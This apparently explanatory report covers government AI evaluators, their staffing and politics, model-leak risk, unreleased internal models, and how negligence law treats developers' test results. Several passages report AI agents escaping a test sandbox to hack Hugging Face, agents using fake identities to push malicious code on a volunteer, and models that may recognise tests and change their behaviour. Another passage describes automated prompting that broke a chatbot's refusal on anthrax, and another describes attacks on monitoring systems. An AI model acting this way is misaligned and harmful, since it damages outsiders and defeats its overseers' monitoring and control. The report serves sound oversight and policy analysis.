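AISI can work quickly. It published findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, and its testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot that spring. Part of this speed comes from automation. When a chatbot refused to explain how to make anthrax, the testers used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it answered. They have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested.

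AISI's pay is a weakness. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. A government body can recruit 100 people on those terms if they want to do public service for a few years, but recruiting several times as many would be much harder.

CAISI's staff may be just as good. Transformer described them as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and they include Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. But the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is only weak evidence about skill, because CAISI has fewer people and may have classified its findings or asked the companies not to publish them. In 2025, CAISI found a serious flaw in ChatGPT Agent that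 OpenAI had missed.

Testing is also getting harder for everyone. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If a developer with full access doesn't have hard enough tests, government evaluators probably face the same problem in some areas. AISI is studying whether models recognize a test and change their behavior, which would make a reassuring result less reliable. Evaluators with a fixed budget can therefore be less certain of their findings each year.

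### CAISI's directors and its missing reports

CAISI went through two directors in four months. Transformer reported that in April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reported that Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting director. CAISI still had no permanent director in early November.

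An interim leader need not do much damage. AISI was also led by an interim, a former senior official from the British intelligence agency GCHQ, from September 2025 until at least the following May, and it kept producing results. The reason for Burns's removal is more worrying, because the people best able to test frontier models often come from the companies that build them, and they now have reason to fear losing a government job because of a former employer.

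In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. ABC News's report that CAISI had stopped publishing its research is too broad. NIST's publication list includes assessments of three Chinese models that CAISI completed after the reported halt: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. CAISI has also published draft guidance on measuring uplift, the extra ability a model gives its users, and is taking comments on it until February 2027.

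So the halt seems to cover only some subjects. One is probably American models, though the halt may have changed little there, since CAISI's list has no full assessment of an American model after OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Another is propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that CAISI had dropped this subject from its latest assessments, although the administration, in its AI plan, had told CAISI to do such work and publish it where appropriate.

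Members of both parties have objected to the secrecy. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House in June to let CAISI publish where possible, because open findings help other researchers and show how Chinese models compare with American ones. In August, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked the White House to explain how it assesses frontier models and limits access to them, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). Nine days later, Khanna asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify, by September 1, the loss of two directors, the block on reports, and the removal of documents about CAISI's testing agreements from the department's website. In November, the White House did not respond to ABC News's specific questions about CAISI.

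### Does it help to be close to the president?

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help run CAISI. Two former officials in ABC News's November account described informal reporting to a White House office, which may be the same arrangement.

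Critics fear that political appointees will change or tone down findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. Cairncross's role adds to the concern, because his office reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to keep new models from AISI, CAISI's closest partner.

Toning down findings would make clean results less reliable, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 20% of models have a serious flaw, and evaluators find it 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they report everything, a model with a clean result has about a 5% chance of a serious flaw. If officials suppress half of the bad findings, that chance rises to 13%. Customers who suspect suppression but don't know how often it happens would have to discount every clean result, including those reported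 honestly.

Supporters of the move reply that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. They have a good point about attention. CAISI apparently tested one of Anthropic's new models days before the Commerce Department's export restrictions took it offline in June, but Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision, which instead came out of arguments among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed why CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where such decisions are made.

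The point about money is weaker because the administration was already seeking the increase to $28 million months before the reported move. It also justified the increase partly as a way to achieve American "technological and marketplace dominance", an awkward goal for a body that may have to report that an American product is dangerous.

On balance, the critics have the stronger case. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISI finding, but the administration has blocked some reports and removed a director partly because of the director's former employer. Moving evaluators closer to the president makes their findings more useful only if officials are willing to hear unwelcome ones. A company in a dispute with the White House, as Anthropic was for much of 2026, may also hesitate to give its most alarming test results to evaluators who work for the administration.

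AISI's position is different, but it isn't fully independent either. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it keeps much of its research private. But it seems to have taken financial conflicts seriously. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining, when the company was worth a tiny fraction of its later value.

### Every tester is another route for theft

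A leak could seriously harm the developer as well as people who have nothing to do with the company. Evaluators often ask for a version of the model with reduced safeguards, and anyone who stole it would not need to get past any refusals.

Each outside party with access adds some risk. If each of *n* parties has a chance *p* of leaking the model in a given year, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

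1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.5%, the total risk is about 1% with two parties and almost 5% with ten. Real risks vary greatly with how each party gets access, so a developer can reduce the total by limiting what evaluators can copy as well as how many there are.

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to match each kind of access to its risks. They wrote the report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, after three workshops, and drew on 39 experts. Google supported the project. The report covers private evaluators rather than government ones, but a model can leak in much the same ways from either. It sorts access into three levels, which match the black-box, grey-box and white-box grades but also cover the documents an evaluator sees.

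| Level | What evaluators get | What they can learn | What a thief could gain from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | The model's answers and basic documents | Whether it gives dangerous answers or has visible weaknesses, but often not why | Answers to train an imitation on |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Next-word probabilities, raw written reasoning, the ability to train the model further, and some internal test results | What it can do when someone tries hard to draw out its abilities, and more of its weak points | Better material for an imitation, and clues to how the developer built it |
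| AL3 (white-box) | The weights, internal activations, training data and design records | Probably the most accurate picture of its risks | The model itself |

Even AL1 carries some risk, because anyone who can send enough prompts can use the answers to train a similar model, a technique called distillation. Hurel and colleagues also list more ordinary failures, such as a stolen password or an account that stays open after a test ends. In their best example, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in 2023, and the complete model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Closing an account doesn't undo a leak like this, because the developer can't take back copies that strangers have already downloaded.

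AISI doesn't get everything in the top level, because developers don't tell it how they trained their leading models. Sharing that information would improve AISI's tests but also make it a more attractive target.

The model under test can be a security problem too. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's July cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project. The RUSI report mainly covers thieves and human error, so a laboratory could follow its advice closely and still fail to contain a model that was trying to escape. Evaluators can also lose access after a containment failure, as Anthropic's pause in outside cyber tests showed.

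Having evaluators work inside a developer's offices can reduce the risk of theft, because the developer can control what leaves the building. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes this arrangement for independent evaluators, with roughly the access of an employee. Evaluators on site will also see sensitive material unrelated to their test, so the paper suggests vetting them, supervising them and making them wait before they join a rival. They could also see models that the developer has no plans to release.

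### Models that never leave the company

Pre-deployment testing usually starts because a developer is about to release a model, so a model used only internally may never be tested. The 2024 American agreements and the June 2026 executive order both tie the government's access to a release, whether to the public or to selected partners. A company could therefore honor both and never show officials its most capable system, as long as it used that system only internally.

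Such models already exist. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5. Staff used it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it trains and evaluates many such exploratory versions as a normal part of research. The gap between internal and released models can be large. Mills (2026) noted in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

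AI models can do harm before they are released. According to *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, and OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible until several days after Hugging Face detected the break-in. Developers also use unreleased models to write code and train later models, so a model with bad goals could weaken safety research or corrupt its successor's training data. A test just before the successor's release might come too late to show how the problem began.

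Senator Banks, a Republican, asked the Treasury how it would close what the America First Policy Institute had called the "undisclosed models loophole". He also asked how hard it would be for China to steal the weights of the strongest unreleased models. More outside testing would help close the loophole but could make the weights easier to steal.

The gap may soon widen. Mills reported on November 24 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Mills relied on more than two dozen sources, mostly unnamed, so the report is good evidence of a serious debate but not of a decision. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said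 "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back.

If the companies kept their best models to themselves, governments could test every major release and still see none of the most dangerous models. An internal-only policy would protect the public from misuse by customers, but not from a model being stolen or escaping during the company's own work.

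Disclosure would at least tell evaluators what to ask for. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose that developers report on four subjects:

- **Capabilities:** how internal models compare with public ones, and how much of the company's computing they use
- **Usage:** what tasks they do, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews
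- **Safety mitigations:** how the company monitors them, and whether it has tried to defeat its own monitoring
- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, who has access, and what it does when a model misbehaves

Developers would update test scores after each major internal change or every 90 days, whichever came first. California and the EU already require some reporting on internal use, but neither specifies these details. Developers could reasonably object that such reports would reveal their research plans to rivals, push those rivals to speed up, or help a misaligned model evade its monitors. Under the proposal, developers would publish only summaries and give the sensitive parts to regulators and trusted outsiders. This would protect trade secrets, but the public would depend on those outsiders to notice a misleading report.

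Embedded evaluators could check what a developer reports. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. After the Hugging Face hack, METR and Redwood Research, another private safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. That visit was less satisfactory because the evaluators couldn't send prompts to the model involved, and had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues want these assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

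The evaluators in these pilots were private, and under this proposal a government body would hear about serious problems only if the company's own oversight had failed to fix them. Governments could send their own evaluators instead, but CAISI would struggle to do so. Placing four evaluators permanently at each of the five developers that have agreements with it would take 20 people, about two-thirds of its probable staff, in addition to those needed to test new releases.

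## What does negligence law make of a developer's test results?

If a model hurts someone, that person's lawyers will want to know what the developer saw in its test results and what it did next. Most American lawsuits over accidental harm allege negligence, meaning that someone caused the harm by failing to take reasonable care. Judges in each state have developed the rules case by case, so the rules vary from state to state. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarizes them in its Restatements of Torts, which courts often follow but don't have to.

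Courts have decided very little about AI developers so far. In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer for the RAND Corporation, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey concluded that developers already face a considerable risk of liability under existing law, though it is uncertain how courts will apply it. They thought a developer could substantially increase that risk by skipping leading safety practices such as rigorous red-teaming.

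### The four elements of negligence

A plaintiff, the person who sues, has to prove four things:

- duty: the developer owed the plaintiff reasonable care
- breach: the developer took less care than a reasonable company would have
- causation: the lack of care led to the harm, in a way closely enough connected to count
- damage: the plaintiff suffered a kind of loss that negligence law compensates

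Under the Third Restatement, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes reasonable care to the people it might hurt. Releasing a model that can help with weapons probably counts as creating such a risk. Duty is less certain when a criminal user does the harm, because people generally have no duty to protect strangers from criminals. But conduct can be negligent because it foreseeably makes someone else's crime possible. Some courts have held drivers liable for leaving the keys in a car that a thief then crashed. A lot will depend on whether a court thinks the developer supplied a dangerous tool or merely failed to stop a crime. A pre-release test result showing that the model can help with weapons helps the plaintiff argue that the developer supplied a dangerous tool, because it shows that the developer knew what the model could do.

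Causation is hard to prove when the attacker had other sources of help. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success with existing tools and a 15% chance with the model. If the attack succeeds, the chance that the model made the difference is 5 in 15, or one in three. A plaintiff has to show that this was more likely than not, so on those figures alone the plaintiff loses. To meet that standard, the figures would have to show that the model more than doubled the attacker's chance of success. Evaluators can estimate these chances by studying how much a model helps human users, and the results could help either side. Logs of the attacker's exchanges with the model might be better evidence than any average.

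The harm must also come from the risk that made the conduct careless. A developer that ignored a warning about hacking would not be liable on that ground if the model instead helped someone make a pathogen.

The damage requirement matters most for hacking. Negligence law readily compensates injury and property damage, but it usually doesn't compensate a stranger for purely financial loss. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied this rule to deny compensation for lost income to businesses whose customers stayed away after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. A company shut down for a week by a model's hacking might be in the same position, unless it had a contract with the developer or could show that the attack damaged its property.

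There are exceptions. In 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta Air Lines pursue most of its claims, including gross negligence, against the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty software update had grounded thousands of Delta flights. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the fault by testing the update on a single computer. But Delta was CrowdStrike's customer, and most victims of an AI-assisted attack would not be customers of the model's developer.

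### When does a test result make release a breach?

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand put breach into a formula. Leaving out a precaution is a breach if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

In an invented example, a developer could spend $30 million on a fix that removes the risk of a $5 billion harm. Before any test, the risk appears to be 0.2%. A $1 million test has a one in ten chance of showing that the risk is 2%, and otherwise shows no risk.

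| What the developer knows | Probability of harm | Expected harm | Cost of fix | Is release without the fix a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.2% | $10 million | $30 million | Apparently not |
| Test finds the danger | 2% | $100 million | $30 million | Yes |
| Test finds no danger | 0% | $0 | $30 million | No |

The first two rows involve the same model and differ only in what the developer knows, which is enough to make an otherwise lawful release careless.

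Testing is itself a precaution, so Hand's formula applies to it too. One time in ten, the test lets the developer avoid $100 million of expected harm by spending $30 million on a fix, a saving of $70 million. The test is therefore worth $7 million in expectation and costs $1 million, so skipping it may also be a breach. Lawyers express this by asking whether a company "knew or should have known" of a danger. If the possible harm were $50 billion, the expected harm without a test would be $100 million, so the developer ought to pay for the $30 million fix whether or not it tests.

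On these numbers, a shallow test that catches the danger half the time is worth only $3.5 million, and a slow one that delays a launch at a cost of $80 million isn't worth running. A developer would surely argue this in court, but a judge might not accept the whole $80 million. Some of the developer's lost sales would go to rivals, whose customers still get a model, so society would lose less than the company does.

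Courts rarely calculate like this. Judges usually tell juries to ask what a reasonable person would have done, and nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe to a tenth of a percentage point. But the Third Restatement lists the same three considerations, and lawyers argue about them even without numbers.

Negligence is also much easier to prove against a developer that tested, found a 2% risk and released the model anyway, because its own results supply most of the evidence the plaintiff needs. If the developer never tested, the plaintiff needs experts to say which test a reasonable company would have run and what it would have found. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, raised a broader difficulty in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts tend to ask whether a defendant failed to take some specific, available precaution, and seldom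 whether it should have gone ahead at all. If nobody knows how to fix a dangerous model, a negligence claim may therefore not address the most important decision, which was to release it. Weil favors strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care.

### Does passing a government test protect a developer?

A developer that passed a government test could tell the jury so, which would help its case but would not be a complete defense. Under the Third Restatement, even a company that obeyed a safety statute can be found negligent if the jury decides that a reasonable company would have done more, though its compliance counts as evidence of care. Passing CAISI's tests has less legal weight than obeying a statute, because CAISI doesn't approve models and Congress hasn't said that the tests replace state law.

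Whether federal approval of a medical product blocks state-law claims depends largely on Congress. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked many state-law claims over its design, because the governing statute barred additional state requirements. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court held that federal approval of a drug's label did not block a claim that the warning was inadequate.

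The plaintiff would also ask what the test covered. A clean result from four days of black-box access is weak evidence that no one could remove the model's safeguards. In the invented example, passing a test that catches the danger half the time lowers the estimated risk only from 0.2% to about 0.1%.

Following industry custom is likewise evidence of care, and departing from it is evidence of carelessness, but neither is conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Most tugs didn't carry such radios, but Hand held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution.

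Five developers now have announced agreements with CAISI, so a plaintiff could argue that early government testing has become customary among the leading companies. Showing a custom for test length or evaluator access would be much harder, because so little about either is public.

A voluntary promise can create a duty. Under the Restatements, someone who takes on a task that protects others must do it with reasonable care if carelessness would increase the danger or if people relied on the task being done. A hospital that bought a model because the developer had promised outside testing might be able to show reliance. Someone who had never heard of the promise probably couldn't, and would have to argue that breaking the promise created more danger than if the developer had never made it.

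Promises are more useful to plaintiffs under consumer-protection law, where the complaint is that a company misled its customers. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging in part that it falsely represented ChatGPT as having gone through adequate safety testing. That claim depends on whether OpenAI's public statements about testing were true, so the test records would be central to it.

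### When does known danger bring punitive damages?

Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish a defendant, and ordinary carelessness isn't enough to justify them. In California the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. If the defendant is a corporation, a director, officer or managing agent must generally have taken part in the conduct or approved it. A test warning that only a junior evaluator saw is therefore much less damaging to a developer than one the chief executive read and overruled.

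In the best-known precedent, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), Ford's crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable in rear-end collisions, and engineers knew of cheap fixes. After a boy was severely burned in a Pinto, a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut that to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld the reduced award. The US Supreme Court has since said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, but if an AI model caused billions of dollars in harm, that limit would still allow punitive damages in the billions.

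State penalties can require less proof of bad intent. Florida's complaint cites a statute under which a company acts willfully if it "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 100,000 users, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion.

### How test results reach a court

A company has to keep relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. In August 2026 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states gave OpenAI reason to expect one. In a letter about the Hugging Face hack, they listed 11 categories of material to preserve, including safety policies for all model evaluations and any staff concerns about safeguards during testing. They warned that failing to preserve it could bring sanctions for spoliation, the loss or destruction of evidence. Alabama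 then subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A state can therefore demand a developer's records before it sues.

Private plaintiffs normally can't get a developer's test results until discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's relevant documents. Those would usually include test reports, emails about them and drafts of a system card. A developer can't withhold a document just by calling it confidential, though a judge can limit who sees it.

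A judge can also make such evidence public. On December 5, 2026, CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* reported that a California judge had ordered the release of a mass shooter's exchanges with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had tried to keep sealed. A developer would have a stronger case for keeping technical details of a model's dangerous abilities secret than OpenAI had for these conversations.

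Public-records requests are a weaker route. Anyone can ask CAISI for documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but the law exempts classified material, trade secrets, and confidential commercial information, a category the Supreme Court interpreted broadly in 2019. A report that a developer normally keeps private and gave to CAISI on a promise of secrecy would very likely be exempt. The exemption applies only to records requests, so a plaintiff can still demand the developer's own copy in discovery, unless the government succeeds in keeping it secret for national security reasons.

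Privilege, a legal right to keep certain documents or communications out of a lawsuit, protects less than companies often hope:

- Attorney-client privilege covers communications made to get legal advice. It doesn't cover the underlying facts, so sending a test report to a lawyer doesn't make the report privileged.
- Work-product protection covers documents prepared because of expected litigation. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on a data breach, since the bank would have commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit. Developers test every major model as a matter of business, so their routine results probably don't qualify either.
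- Some companies have asked for a privilege for honest self-criticism. Most federal courts have been unwilling to grant one, and in 1992 the appeals court that covers California refused to protect routine safety reviews done before an accident.

Most federal appeals courts hold that a company that voluntarily shows a privileged document to the government can no longer claim attorney-client privilege over it against anyone else. A developer loses little legal protection by giving CAISI its raw test results, which probably weren't privileged anyway, but it has good reason to hold back its lawyers' assessment of what those results mean.

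### The leading suits against AI developers

By December 2026, dozens of families and at least nine states had sued OpenAI. The suits most relevant to test results followed a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, when Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, counted 41 suits in a US federal court in California, brought by plaintiffs including survivors, victims' families and the provincial government. OpenAI's safety system had flagged the shooter's account for conversations about gun violence, and the company closed the account in June 2025 without telling the police. The plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI has said it concluded that the threat didn't meet its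 threshold for contacting them.

If the plaintiffs are right about the two reviewers, they have good evidence that OpenAI could foresee the danger, but that doesn't establish a duty. California courts usually require a special relationship before they hold someone responsible for failing to prevent another person's crime. One plaintiff, Mark Stacey, whose wife died in the shooting, relies on a California precedent that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role to a psychotherapist for some users. OpenAI answered on November 18 that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games.

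OpenAI's argument about therapists is reasonable, because therapists' duty grew out of a professional relationship with a patient. The free-speech argument is weaker against a claim that the company should have called the police, because failing to report a flagged account is different from publishing the chatbot's words. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida also declined to accept a similar defense at an early stage of a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's death. The parties later agreed to settle, so no higher court ruled on the point.

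OpenAI has a stronger defense when it had no specific warning. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argues it could not have known what the gunman planned. A test result falls between these two cases. A developer learns from it that some user could do serious harm with the model, but not which user, so it supports a duty to build better safeguards more than a duty to warn the police. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* covers another suit that is closer to a claim about inadequate safeguards. It alleges that ChatGPT wrote a "personalized plan" to help a North Carolina woman murder her husband.

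In a separate group of suits, users or their families blame ChatGPT itself. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into one week. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a litigation group, announced more negligence suits in the same court, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the courts had combined many of the group's earlier cases into one California proceeding. These cases involve no criminal third party, so duty is easier to argue. Causation is often harder, because suicide can have many causes.

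The states suing OpenAI rely mostly on consumer-protection law. Florida's suit has ten counts, including two for negligence and two for product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Eight more states sued on October 14, accusing OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims and releasing one model after another with too little testing. They cite whistleblowers and other internal critics as evidence that the company should have known of the dangers. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they mostly represent one legal theory rather than eight independent judgments.

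| Suits | Safety finding or failure alleged | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge (41 suits) | Two reviewers recommended contacting the authorities | OpenAI sought dismissal in November; judge ordered release of the chats by December 5 |
| Florida State University shooting | ChatGPT encouraged the gunman | OpenAI has sought dismissal |
| Private suits in San Francisco | Rushed testing of GPT-4o, in the Raine case | Many combined into one proceeding; more expected to join |
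| Florida | Inadequate safety testing, and false claims about it | Filed in June; pending in October |
| Eight other states | Warnings from whistleblowers; the Hugging Face hack | Filed in October |

These are allegations, and plaintiffs choose the most damaging version of events. The internal findings they cite are mostly staff warnings and public incident reports. Courts apparently haven't yet had to decide how much weight to give a government evaluator's report on an unreleased model.

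### The July 2026 test incidents

In July 2026, a test led to a real attack when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. According to a technical report from OpenAI, the agents were being tested on hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but the unreleased model drove most of the activity. The state attorneys general, citing Hugging Face's account, put the number of hostile actions at more than 17,000.

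A plaintiff could establish duty more easily here than in the shooting cases, because OpenAI created the risk by running the test and its own agents did the damage, with no criminal user involved.

There is also substantial evidence of breach. According to OpenAI's report, agents had used the same internal software in May to communicate with one another in unexpected ways, and had compromised it in early July, causing an outage. The attorneys general also cited press reports that monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests. OpenAI can reply that the agents finally escaped through a different, previously unknown flaw, but this is of limited help because a defendant generally has to foresee the kind of harm rather than the exact way it happens. OpenAI also concluded that the monitoring on its public products would have recognized the activity as unsafe. A plaintiff would point out that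 the company already had a suitable precaution and could have used it to watch the agents without restricting them.

OpenAI says it detected the unexpected behavior and investigated, while the attorneys general say Hugging Face noticed first and reported the intrusion to the FBI. Discovery would probably show who noticed first.

Causation looks straightforward, since hacking outsiders is the risk that an isolated test environment is meant to prevent. Damage is harder to establish, because Hugging Face's losses were probably mostly the cost of investigating and securing its systems, which a court might treat as purely financial. The states can avoid this problem by suing under statutes that don't require proof of injury to a particular person. Iowa's October suit includes a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, so a court may have to rule on what careful testing involves.

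The second incident happened at AISI, which ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against outsiders. Mythos 5 was responsible in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). In the worst case, an agent used fake identities to pressure a volunteer to accept its malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters, so the incident did not involve an escape.

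If an American court applied the same four elements, AISI would probably owe a duty for the same reason as OpenAI. AISI's own account contains much of the case for breach. AISI had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. Some of the agents had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by legitimate means. AISI was already using finer network controls in all its other evaluations, which suggests that using them here would have been practical.

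In its defense, AISI said its configuration had been common practice in the field. It stopped every run within an hour of the first alert, but the behavior had begun up to three days earlier. Even so, a negligence claim would almost certainly fail, because negligence law requires harm and AISI found that none had resulted.

If the malicious code had spread, its victims might have sued Anthropic as well. Anthropic supplied the model, but AISI chose the task, internet access and monitoring, so AISI would probably bear most of the responsibility. Anthropic's position would be worse if it had known the model behaved this way and hadn't warned AISI. An American victim of a CAISI test would face another obstacle, because the federal government can't be sued over many of its officials' policy choices.

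Both organizations promised better monitoring and tighter controls afterward. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use such later improvements to prove negligence, so that companies aren't punished for making repairs. But everyone else can still learn from the published accounts. In late July, Anthropic disclosed break-ins during its own tests. In August, Meta disclosed that a mistake by an outside testing firm had let a Meta model reach the internet and exploit a flaw in another company's service, eWeek reported. After four such disclosures in about three weeks, a developer or evaluator that gives a capable agent the same freedom will find it very hard to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

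### How English law differs

Negligence in English law has the same four elements. Judges weigh the probability and seriousness of harm against the burden of precautions, but they don't use Hand's formula. English courts are also reluctant to make one person pay for another's crime, or for a stranger's purely financial loss. Public bodies such as AISI are generally liable on the same principles as private ones.

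English cases differ from American ones mainly in procedure and money. A judge decides them without a jury, and the loser usually pays much of the winner's legal costs, which discourages speculative suits. Parties must disclose documents that hurt their own case, but they can't normally question the other side's staff under oath before trial, as American lawyers do. Punitive damages are rare, but a court can award them when a defendant calculated that it would earn more by breaking the law than it would have to pay in compensation, so an internal memo making that comparison would be dangerous in England too.

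Under English law, a company can also usually show a privileged document to a public body in confidence, for a limited purpose, without losing the privilege against others. A developer could therefore give AISI its lawyers' assessment of a test result with less legal risk than if it gave the same document to CAISI.

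## Does the threat of lawsuits make developers disclose more or less?

In a lawsuit, a test result can be the best evidence that a developer was careful or that it was careless, depending on what the developer did after seeing it. A developer that expects lawsuits must decide separately whether to run a test, whether to tell the government what it found, and whether to tell the public. The threat of liability can encourage one of these steps while discouraging another.

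| Choice | How liability encourages it | How liability discourages it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A court may blame the developer for a danger that a test would have found | A bad result forces the developer to pay for a fix or risk a much worse lawsuit |
| Telling the government | It is evidence of care, and evaluators may find a flaw before anyone gets hurt | It creates more records and more witnesses |
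| Telling the public | Customers and investors can sue over a danger the developer hid | Victims learn that they may have a claim, and any mistake may count as a misleading statement |

A company might therefore test thoroughly and show CAISI everything but publish almost nothing, or it might publish a great deal about tests too shallow to find much.

### When is it cheaper not to know?

The main economic analysis of the first choice is Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). Shavell concluded that a company's legal incentive to find out how dangerous its own activity is depends largely on how courts treat ignorance.

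The invented example from the discussion of negligence shows why. In it, a $1 million test has a one in ten chance of showing that a model needs a $30 million fix to prevent a $5 billion harm. Testing therefore has an expected cost to the developer of $4 million, which is $1 million for the test plus a one in ten chance of paying $30 million for the fix.

Suppose courts ask only whether the developer responded reasonably to what it knew. A developer that never tested knew of an expected harm of $10 million, too little to justify a $30 million fix. It wasn't negligent, so it pays nothing even if the harm happens, and it saves the $4 million that testing would have cost.

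If courts instead ask what the developer should have known, skipping such a cheap and useful test is negligent, and a developer that skips it can expect to pay $10 million in damages. Testing still costs $4 million, so it saves the developer $6 million. Strict liability has the same effect here, because the developer pays for the harm whatever it knew.

| Rule the court applies | Expected cost of ignorance | Expected cost of testing | Cheaper choice |
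|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, judged by what the developer knew | $0 | $4 million | Ignorance |
| Negligence, judged by what it should have known | $10 million | $4 million | Testing |
| Strict liability | $10 million | $4 million | Testing |
| Negligence, judged by what it knew, if the harm would be $50 billion | $30 million | $4 million | Testing |

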